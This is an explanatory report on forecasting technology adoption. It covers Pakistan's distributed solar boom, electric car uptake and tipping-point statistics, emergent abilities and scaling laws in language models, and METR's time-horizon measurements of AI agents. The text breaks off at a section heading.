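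In 2015, Pakistan's government began building several large power stations with Chinese support. According to REN21, planners expected a better electricity supply to bring economic growth, which would increase demand further. By 2024, Pakistan had about 45 GW of generating capacity on the grid, 50% more than peak demand, and grid electricity sales were falling. pv magazine's *Distributed solar supplied 27% of Pakistan's electricity in 2025* (2026) reports that the solar boom surprised grid operators because customers led it and it happened so fast.

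International forecasters had long underestimated solar. For years, the International Energy Agency's outlooks projected that annual installations would level off, but they kept growing. BloombergNEF did better on Pakistan, predicting 10 to 15 GW of new solar for 2024. Jones and colleagues estimate an average of 13.5 GW a year, which is within that range. However, BloombergNEF based its prediction on import records and satellite images of a boom already under way.

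Some observers underestimated even how much of Pakistan's electricity solar already supplied. WRI expected the share to reach 20% by 2026, but according to Jones and colleagues, it had passed that level by mid-2025.

A good forecast of world panel prices would not have been enough to predict when the boom would happen. In 2021, a forecaster might have expected panel prices to follow their long-run trend and dollar tariffs to stay constant. With the system costs assumed above, panels would then have had to fall to about 2 cents a watt to give the payback periods that buyers had in 2024, and the forecaster would have expected that price in about 2046. Someone who knew the 2025 panel price in advance would have done much better, predicting payback periods of about 3 to 5 years by 2025. But panels cost much the same in many other countries, and Bazilian and Chattopadhyay note that solar spread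 faster in Pakistan than in almost any comparable country. To predict that the boom would happen in Pakistan, the forecaster would also have needed to predict the country's tariffs, which depended on power-station contracts, the rupee and the conditions of its loans from the International Monetary Fund.

Saudi Arabia complicates this explanation. It imported almost exactly as many Chinese panels as Pakistan did in both 2023 and 2024, but nearly all of them went to large solar farms in the desert. Imports rose in both countries at the same time, which suggests that the glut of cheap panels influenced the timing, even though the buyers and their reasons were very different.

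Customs records gave a more useful warning than price forecasts. Pakistan's panel imports more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, and their largest year came after that. The records still needed careful reading, because traders had reasons to overstate the value of their shipments and often bought panels long before anyone installed them. For the year to June 2024, China recorded exporting 31 million panels to Pakistan, while Pakistan recorded importing about 50 million.

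## Electric cars in Norway, China, Europe and the United States

In 2025 electric cars made up about 97% of new car sales in Norway, 55% in China, 28% in Europe and 10% in the United States. The battery is the most expensive part of an electric car, and it had been getting cheaper worldwide for 15 years. According to *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025), the average inflation-adjusted price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is an average fall of 16% a year.

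Battery pack prices have not fallen every year. The average rose in 2022, when raw materials became more expensive. It then fell from $139 per kWh in 2023 to $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). In 2026 it rose again, by 5% to $117. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes this rise to strong demand for grid storage batteries, more expensive materials, Chinese tax changes and American tariffs. BloombergNEF, which runs the price survey, had expected a fall. Prices for electric car packs rose only 2%, to $104. In Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou expects prices to keep falling over the coming years, but more slowly than before.

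### The $100 battery

For years, many analysts expected electric cars to match petrol cars on price, and then reach the mass market, once battery packs cost $100 per kWh. Energy-Storage.news reported in late 2021 that BloombergNEF predicted the average pack price would drop below $100 by 2024. The 2024 average was $115, but American consumer prices had risen by about 15% in between, so that was worth roughly $100 in 2021 dollars.

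Battery packs for fully electric cars fell below $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and averaged $99 in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Whether they have crossed the $100 threshold depends on which year's dollars are used, because the 2025 price is about $102 in 2026 dollars.

By the end of 2025, electric cars in China cost no more than petrol cars in almost every class, but in Europe and North America they were still more expensive. McKerracher considers battery prices a big part of the reason. Packs averaged $84 per kWh in China, and cost 44% more in North America and 56% more in Europe. At those prices, a 60 kWh battery costs about $2,800 more in Europe than in China.

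The same percentage cut in battery prices also saves less than it used to, so the rest of the car is now the main obstacle to lower car prices. In 2010 a 60 kWh pack would have cost $88,000, and a 16% price cut would have saved $14,000. At $108 per kWh, a 16% cut saves about $1,000, or 3% of the price of a $35,000 car.

Carmakers and buyers also put some of the savings into bigger cars. The International Energy Agency estimates in *Global EV Outlook 2026* that if buyers had not moved towards SUVs and other large models since 2021, fully electric cars in Germany would have been about 20% cheaper in 2025. Instead, they cost about 20% more than petrol cars on average, a wider gap than in 2021.

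### How fast each market changed

Electric cars in the table include plug-in hybrids, which have both a charging socket and a petrol engine. The 2025 figures are from the IEA, and earlier figures are approximate.

| Year | Norway | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2018 | 49% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 2020 | 75% | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| 2022 | 88% | 29% | 21% | 8% |
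| 2024 | 92% | 49% | 21% | 10% |
| 2025 | 97% | 55% | 28% | 10% |

Only Norway has completed the transition from 10% to 90%, which took about nine years from early 2014. China went from 10% to 50% in about four years, slightly less than Norway's four and a half. Europe passed 10% in 2020 and took five years to reach 28%, while Norway made the same rise in little more than two. The American share has stayed at around 10%, so its transition time can't be measured yet.

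These are shares of new sales. Electric cars make up a smaller share of the cars on the road because older cars stay in use for years after buyers switch, as farm horses did in the 1930s after farmers stopped buying them. At the end of 2025, just over a third of the cars on Norway's roads were electric, compared with 13% in China and 5% in Europe.

### Taxes, models and tariffs

Electric cars passed 10% of new car sales in Norway while batteries were still expensive. If prices had fallen steadily by 16% a year from 2010, a pack would have cost about $800 per kWh in early 2014, eight times the supposed threshold of $100. Tax breaks made up the difference. Norway charges a heavy registration tax on petrol cars and exempts electric cars from most of it. It also exempts them from value-added tax up to a price limit, which it cut from 500,000 kroner in 2025 to 300,000 in 2026. At Norway's 25%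 rate, the 2025 exemption was worth up to about $11,600, equivalent to cutting the price of a 60 kWh battery by $190 per kWh.

A tax difference can shift car sales quickly. Türkiye taxed most fully electric cars at 10% and petrol cars at 45% to 80%, and the electric share of sales rose from just over 1% in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025.

China also subsidised electric cars, but its buyers now need the subsidies less. The IEA finds that nearly 70% of the fully electric cars sold there in 2025 were cheaper than their petrol equivalents before any incentives. Buyers could choose from nearly 700 electric models, 60% more than the number of conventional models.

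Price parity was neither sufficient nor necessary for high sales. In 2021 about half of the fully electric cars sold in China were already cheaper than their equivalents, yet electric cars had only around 16% of the market. In 2025 medium-sized electric cars still cost almost 15% more than petrol ones, but they took over 40% of sales in their class. Mexican buyers paid almost the same for fully electric and conventional cars that year, but electric cars of all kinds made up only 7% of sales. These averages are a rough guide, since the cars people bought are not a random sample of the cars on offer. Still, some drivers will evidently pay extra for an electric car, while others won't buy one even at the same price.

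In Europe, the timing of growth in electric car sales depended heavily on regulation. Sales stagnated from 2022 to 2024, then rose by more than 30% in 2025, when stricter European Union limits on average carbon dioxide emissions took effect. Carmakers brought out cheaper models to meet the limits, but fewer than 10% of fully electric models cost less than $30,000, compared with about 25% of petrol models.

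American buyers have even fewer cheap electric cars to choose from. Fewer than 20% of electric models start below $40,000, roughly the median price people pay for a petrol car, and over 85% are large cars or SUVs. In 2024 the government put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, which are the cheapest in the world. Tariffs and the cost of moving production to the United States helped raise North American battery prices by 16% in 2026, to $145 per kWh.

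Until September 2025, American buyers could claim a tax credit of up to $7,500 for an electric car. A 60 kWh battery pack cost slightly less than that at the year's North American price, so even free batteries would only have roughly offset the loss of the full credit. But many cars did not qualify, and federal support averaged less than $3,500 per electric car sold in 2025.

The effect of charging is harder to separate from the other causes, because companies tend to build chargers where electric cars are already selling. Range should rarely be a problem for daily driving, since the average fully electric car can travel almost 380 km on a charge and the average American drives about 65 km a day. Drivers without private parking may still find charging inconvenient, which the IEA gives as one reason for slow sales in Japan.

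The price of petrol also matters. During the energy crisis of 2026, electric car sales in Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam roughly doubled between March and June compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). Petrol had become more expensive, as the alternative to solar panels had in Pakistan.

### Has the market passed a tipping point?

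Jean-Francois Mercure and colleagues argue in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Nature Communications) that China and Europe have passed the point where the switch to electric cars sustains itself. They analysed sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. The combined fleet of electric and hybrid cars doubled every 1.5 years, according to the University of Exeter's summary, *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*. Sales doubled every year in China, every 1.3 years in the European Union and every 1.7 years in the United States. Sales of conventional cars began falling around 2019 and kept falling after the pandemic, while the range of conventional models shrank.

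A tipping point here means a critical mass of buyers, beyond which most of the market eventually follows. As in the threshold model, this happens because feedback outweighs the differences between buyers. Mercure's group points to batteries that get cheaper as factories make more of them, a growing choice of models, and subsidies working together with rules that require carmakers to sell electric cars. They think carbon taxes played little or no part.

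The most unusual evidence comes from a statistical test that climate scientists use to detect approaching tipping points. A stable system recovers quickly from a disturbance. As it nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly, which researchers call a loss of resilience. Mercure and colleagues looked for this slowing in pre-pandemic data on the market share of combustion cars. If these cars were losing their dominance, their share should have taken longer and longer to recover after a bad month.

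Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, explain the method in detail. All three also worked on the Nature Communications study. They begin by drawing a smooth curve through the data and subtracting it, which leaves only the short-term ups and downs. They then estimate how much of each deviation x survives into the next period:

xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + random shock.

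If α is 0.5 and combustion cars lose four percentage points of market share in an unusual month, they are still two points down the next month and one point down the month after. If α is 0.9, they are still 3.6 points down and then 3.2. At α = 1, the loss never fades. The swings also grow as α rises, because the variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − α². The variance of x is therefore 1.3 times the shock variance when α is 0.5 and 5.3 times when α is 0.9.

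The researchers calculate α and the variance within a window of time, such as two years, then slide the window forward and calculate them again. Kendall's τ measures how consistently each has tended to rise, from −1 if it always fell to 1 if it always rose. The researchers then shuffle the deviations into random order 10,000 times and repeat the calculation each time. If few of the shuffled series show as strong a rise as the real one, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

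An earlier version of the test covered combustion cars' market share in five countries from 2009 to 2019. In Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023), both signals rise in the United Kingdom, France and China, where electric car sales later surged. Sales also surged in Germany, but the rise in α there is unconvincing. In the United States, which had no surge, neither signal rises. The results mostly fit the theory, but five countries are a small sample.

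Boulton and colleagues used daily data from a British website for mostly second-hand cars to measure the share of advert views that went to fully electric cars between 2018 and July 2023. The share jumped on five occasions, twice after the government announced dates for banning new petrol cars and three times during fuel shortages or price rises. It soon returned to normal after the November 2020 jump, but took more than six times as long after the one in June 2022. Both α and the variance rose over the whole period (τ = 0.76 and 0.89), and shuffling the data rarely produced trends as strong. When the researchers divided the adverts by price, most of the trends were no longer statistically significant.

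### Would sales data show such a signal?

Rising variance is weak evidence of a loss of stability in a growing market. Suppose electric sales typically swing by a fifth from month to month. The swings are 0.2 percentage points when electric cars make up 1% of the market, and 1 point when they make up 5%. The variance has grown 25-fold without any loss of stability, and combustion cars' share shows nearly the same swings in reverse. This growth alone does not raise α, so α is the more informative signal. Of the two, only α failed to rise clearly in Germany, Europe's largest market for electric cars.

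Slow recovery can also have an ordinary cause. If petrol stays expensive for weeks, people will keep looking at electric cars for weeks. Boulton and colleagues say they control for differences between events by measuring each recovery relative to its own peak. This corrects for the size of the jump, but not for how long its cause lasted. The shuffling test is also limited because it compares the data with a series that has no memory. A series with strong but constant memory would be a more relevant comparison.

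Boulton's group acknowledges that the signals can rise for other reasons and that sudden spikes in interest violate one of the method's assumptions. They varied the smoothing and the window length and still found increases. They also think researchers need independent evidence that a market can tip, and they cite Norway. But Norway had very large tax exemptions during its switch, so its experience shows that a market can change quickly, but not whether the change would have continued without them.

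The method also assumes that pressure on the system builds slowly. Boulton and colleagues argue that this holds for cars because governments have tightened emission rules gradually. But the abrupt change in European sales came in 2020, when a much stricter European Union emissions limit began to apply. Carmakers would have had to sell more electric cars that year even if the market for petrol cars had been stable.

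### S-curves and reversals

Some researchers call the steepest part of an S-curve its tipping point. By that definition every successful technology has one, including those that spread only because the price gradually fell low enough for more buyers. Fast growth is consistent with both this gradual process and a sudden threshold. Growth in electric car sales has also slowed since the study's data ended. World sales rose by 20% in 2025, a rate that would double them in just under four years, and they have grown by a fairly constant 3.5 million cars a year since 2021.

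Forecasts based on tipping points have a mixed record. Global Tipping Points' *Improving passenger transport with the transition to electric vehicles* (2023) described Europe and Asia as on course for electric cars to pass 50% of new car sales rapidly. China passed 50% within two years, while Europe reached 28%. Global Tipping Points also cited an earlier forecast that medium-sized electric cars would match petrol cars on price, without subsidies, as early as 2024 in Europe and 2025 in China. In 2025 they still cost about 15% more than petrol cars in Germany, and the gap was slightly smaller in China, though these averages don't compare identical cars. Mercure and colleagues now expect price parity between 2025 and 2028 in Europe and China, between 2026 and 2030 in the United States, Canada and South Korea, and between 2030 and 2035 elsewhere.

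A simpler rule fared worse. *Why electric car adoption is set to accelerate in some countries* (The National, 2023) put the tipping point at 10% of new car sales, counting plug-in hybrids, after which sales tend to go mainstream. Canada was at almost 17% in 2024, when its main subsidy ran out, and its share fell to 11% in 2025. In New Zealand, sales dropped 70% in 2024 after the government ended a discount. American sales in the last quarter of 2025, just after the tax credit expired, were 45% lower than a year earlier. Some buyers had rushed to beat the deadline, which exaggerates the drop, but *The point of no return* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that sales were still down 28% in the first quarter of 2026.

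Mercure's group never claimed that the United States had tipped, so these reversals don't contradict its main finding. Mercure describes the change in the leading markets as "quite hard to reverse", but he also urges governments in China and Europe to intensify or at least maintain their policies so that costs keep falling for other countries. If sales there would sustain themselves, weaker policies should slow the switch but not reverse it.

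China has begun to test whether the switch to electric cars can continue with less government support. In January 2026 it halved its purchase-tax break for electric cars and tightened its trade-in subsidies. Total car sales then fell by more than 20% in the first half of the year. Electric sales fell too, but the IEA expects full-year electric sales to roughly match 2025, which would raise their share above 60%. That would be consistent with a self-sustaining switch, although the fuel crisis also helped electric cars and some support remains. Norway is due to abolish its purchase-tax exemption completely in 2028, with hardly any petrol cars left in its showrooms.

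## Language-model skills that appear suddenly with scale

A language model's average prediction error falls about as smoothly as the price of a solar panel, but some of its skills have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers disagree about how much of this suddenness is real and how much comes from the way people score the tests.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text by giving every possible token a probability. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that come next get higher probabilities. The loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 if q was 50%, 0.11 if q was 90%, and 0 if q was 100%. A model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a large body of text.

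Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train.

A scaling law relates these quantities to the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

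loss = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict every word of a text. Researchers fit E and the other constants to models they have already trained. If a and b are both 0.3, quadrupling the compute lets a developer double both N and D, which shrinks each of the last two terms by 19%. The loss above E is then proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.

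Loss therefore falls smoothly as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years and a developer's budget stays the same, compute doubles every two years and the excess loss falls by 10% with each doubling. Budgets have also grown, so compute has grown faster than this. If it grows fourfold a year, the low end of the range since 2010, the excess loss falls by 19% a year.

### Skills missing from smaller models

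In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted that loss had followed scaling laws across more than seven orders of magnitude, but found dozens of abilities that had not improved so steadily. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near random guessing until compute reaches some critical amount, then climbs well above chance. The table gives the scale at which five such abilities had appeared by 2022.

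| Skill | Model and parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, writing out the intermediate steps | LaMDA, 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a test of 57 subjects including maths, history and law | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
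| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest threshold is about 28,000 times the lowest, though the models also differ in other ways. Even experts misjudged individual skills. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the major design changes they had proposed, mainly because it was larger.

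The threshold for a skill can also move. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow instructions. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon achieved the same benefit in smaller models with a different design.

Three-digit addition became a standard example of a sudden jump in skill. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The largest model took 13 times as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter model. Training compute usually grows four- to sixfold a year, so the jump from 8% to 80%, which looks sudden on a chart, represents one and a half to two years of progress.

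Krakauer and colleagues also object to the word "emergence". In physics it refers to a simpler description that still predicts what a system does, such as describing a liquid by its pressure and flow instead of its molecules. Such a description can develop gradually, and an abrupt rise in a test score doesn't show that a model has developed one.

### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer takes 20 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

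| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability e^(−loss), it gets n tokens right with probability e^(−n × loss). The loss can therefore fall smoothly while the score for the whole answer stays near zero and then rises sharply.

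For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall by a factor of 22 (ln 10 ÷ −ln 0.9), whatever the length of the answer. If the loss on a task halves every year, the rise takes four and a half years for both a one-token and a 20-token answer, but it starts 4.3 years later for the 20-token answer. A longer answer therefore delays the rise without making it faster. The rise seems more sudden because the model already gets a single token right 89% of the time when the 20-token score reaches 10%, and anyone who saw only the score would have missed that progress.

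Three-digit addition fits this account fairly well. If −ln(score) falls as a power of the model's size, extrapolating from the two smaller models gives 72% for the largest, which actually scored 80%. Because the 1% score is rounded, the prediction could range from 63% to 81%. This calculation was made with hindsight, and a real forecaster would have had to choose the right formula and trust a score of 1%. The exponent is also about 0.8, far steeper than the 0.15 assumed above for loss in general. Scoring can explain why the rise seemed sudden, but not why arithmetic improved so much faster than prediction as a whole.

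Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 and related models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Short tests can miss this, since a model that answers 1% of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test more than a third of the time.

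"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two ways of scoring. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly. The other gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. When the researchers scored LaMDA's answers by the probabilities it gave, its jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

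Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still close to random. But they argued that this didn't explain why the scores eventually rose, or help predict the scale at which they would.

All-or-nothing scores also often match what users need. A program with one wrong line in 20 may not run, and an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. For such uses the sudden change is real, though a forecaster who measures the individual steps may be able to predict it.

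The change is less sharp if someone can catch mistakes. For example, a faulty program often fails with an error message, and a programmer can correct the faulty line. If checking removes half the errors of a model that gets 95% of steps right, its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Errors also tend to cluster in hard questions, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If a model gets 99% of steps right on half the questions and 91% on the other half, its average is still 95%, but it answers 48% of 20-step questions correctly instead of 36%.

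### Thresholds that finer scoring does not remove

Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with equal loss did equally well on a range of tasks, regardless of size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a specific value, even when the score was continuous.

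A loss threshold works like a threshold price. A forecaster who knew its value could use a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach it. But models whose loss is above the threshold all perform at chance, so their scores don't reveal where it is. The value also may not apply to another developer's models, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different skills.

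A model's design can also impose a hard limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the stages through which it processes a text. A model with fewer layers cannot solve the problem, however its performance is scored.

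Skills can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size with different random starting values. One task was to continue a string of numbers that the model had already seen once. The probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000.

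The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to use. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens when predicting the next one, and each model has many attention "heads" that do this in parallel. For the repetition task, one head had to learn to attend to the previous token and another to find the earlier copy of the string. When Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the version of the model saved just before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

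Larger models usually learned the task earlier. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. A model's overall loss can still fall smoothly if it learns many such skills at different times, just as total sales can rise smoothly even though each customer buys on a particular day.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined this element of chance. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, yet at many sizes they split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers. As size increased, the share of successful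 models mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last part of Qwen2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, in 80 random ways and trained each version further. When a tenth of the new training data was MMLU questions, some versions learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and others scored almost zero. When the share was above a fifth, all 80 learned to do so. A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned consistently when the share was a tenth. Resetting one part of a finished model isn't the same as training a large model from scratch, which would be too expensive to repeat 80 times.

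A company that trains only one model of its largest size therefore can't tell whether a new skill was almost certain to appear or appeared by chance in that run. If the chance was 50%, the best possible forecast would have been a 50% chance.

### Predicting test scores

Loss has been a poor predictor of individual test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated wildly or showed no trend. Small changes in test setup also mattered. For example, one question-answering test gave a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices. Some of these failures may reflect the narrow range of models tested rather than the tasks themselves.

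An average score can also hide opposing trends. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* groups test questions by difficulty. As models grow, results on hard questions get worse and then improve, while results on easy questions improve, get worse and then improve again. These trends initially offset each other, so the overall score barely changes. It rises sharply once results on the easy questions start improving again.

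Researchers have therefore looked for measures that change before the test score does. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give a model an expert's written solution and check how well it predicts each token, without requiring it to solve the problem itself. They record, for example, whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices, and can give extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. Combining ten measures with eight weightings gives 80 "proxy metrics".

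The forecasting test used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the first 80,000 training steps were used to predict scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, which takes about 18 times as much compute to reach.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error | Largest error on one test |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics | 2.4 percentage points | 6.9 points |
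| Loss | 5.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Compute | 5.5 points | 12.9 points |

The proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. Their largest error came on a test where extrapolating from compute was almost exactly right. They still avoided very large errors, which is useful to someone who can't know in advance which method will work best.

Proxy metrics were also much better than loss on general text at comparing models. Across 18 models and six difficult reasoning tests, their rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.36 for loss. But this comparison used models that already existed. The forecasts of future scores all came from one training run, so they don't show that the method can predict a larger model's scores from smaller models. Patel and colleagues also did not forecast scores on hard reasoning tests or agentic tasks. The best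 proxy varied from one use to another.

### Predicting when a skill will appear

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a skill would jump. The skill was again copying from an earlier repetition, in very small models trained on an artificial language. Previous research had shown that a model first develops a head that attends to the previous token, so Howe began forecasting when that head's score passed a fixed level.

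In 30 training runs with identical settings, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The signal came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training up to that point. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within it in all of the other 15. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning. The runs didn't vary much, so even guessing step 6,525 every time would have been off by at most 875 steps.

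Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training data, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The tests also included models that could never learn to copy, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Forecasters need such cases to measure how often a signal gives false alarms.

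The rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that couldn't learn to copy in a language designed to cause false alarms, where looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than copying. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed every false alarm. Halving the learning rate (how much each step adjusts the model) more than doubled the gap between signal and skill. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal came. This worked in all five runs of a further test.

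The same early signal preceded copying in three families of publicly available models. However, Howe's method, like counting neutrons in Fermi's pile, works only if one already knows what to measure. Developers rarely know which internal change will precede a skill they care about, and for their largest models they have neither dozens of repeated runs nor versions that cannot learn the skill.

### From loss to a useful skill

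Loss is still the easiest of these quantities to forecast, but even for loss, small experiments have limits. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well, but only when the researchers had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't find the law reliably. Extrapolations to much larger models varied widely, because small models contain little information about the loss that remains at unlimited scale.

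An average over many skills should be easier to forecast than any one of them, because their thresholds are spread out and some of the random variation cancels. Mertens and colleagues found mostly gradual improvement across thousands of workplace tasks, which is consistent with this. But a translator or a programmer needs to know about a few particular skills, and the average may be a poor guide to those.

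A forecaster also has to decide how reliable a model must be at a particular skill. A model that gets 96.6% of steps right completes a 20-step task half the time, which may be enough if a person can quickly check the result. Completing it 99% of the time requires 99.95% accuracy per step. If the error rate per step halves every year, models will meet the second standard about six years after the first.

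## AI agents in software and office work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and works through many steps without a person directing each one. Small error rates matter more in longer tasks, so researchers often measure agents by the length of the tasks they can finish.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's suite had 228 tasks by January 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents attempt each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

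ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β is the slope. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The agent usually finishes them several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

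| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but every 131 days measured from 2023 and every 89 days measured from 2024. The research group Epoch AI also found a recent acceleration on three measures of AI progress, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them.

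Even a forecaster who knew the trend well underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, already half the year-end forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test had few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

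By May METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

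### What the horizon depends on

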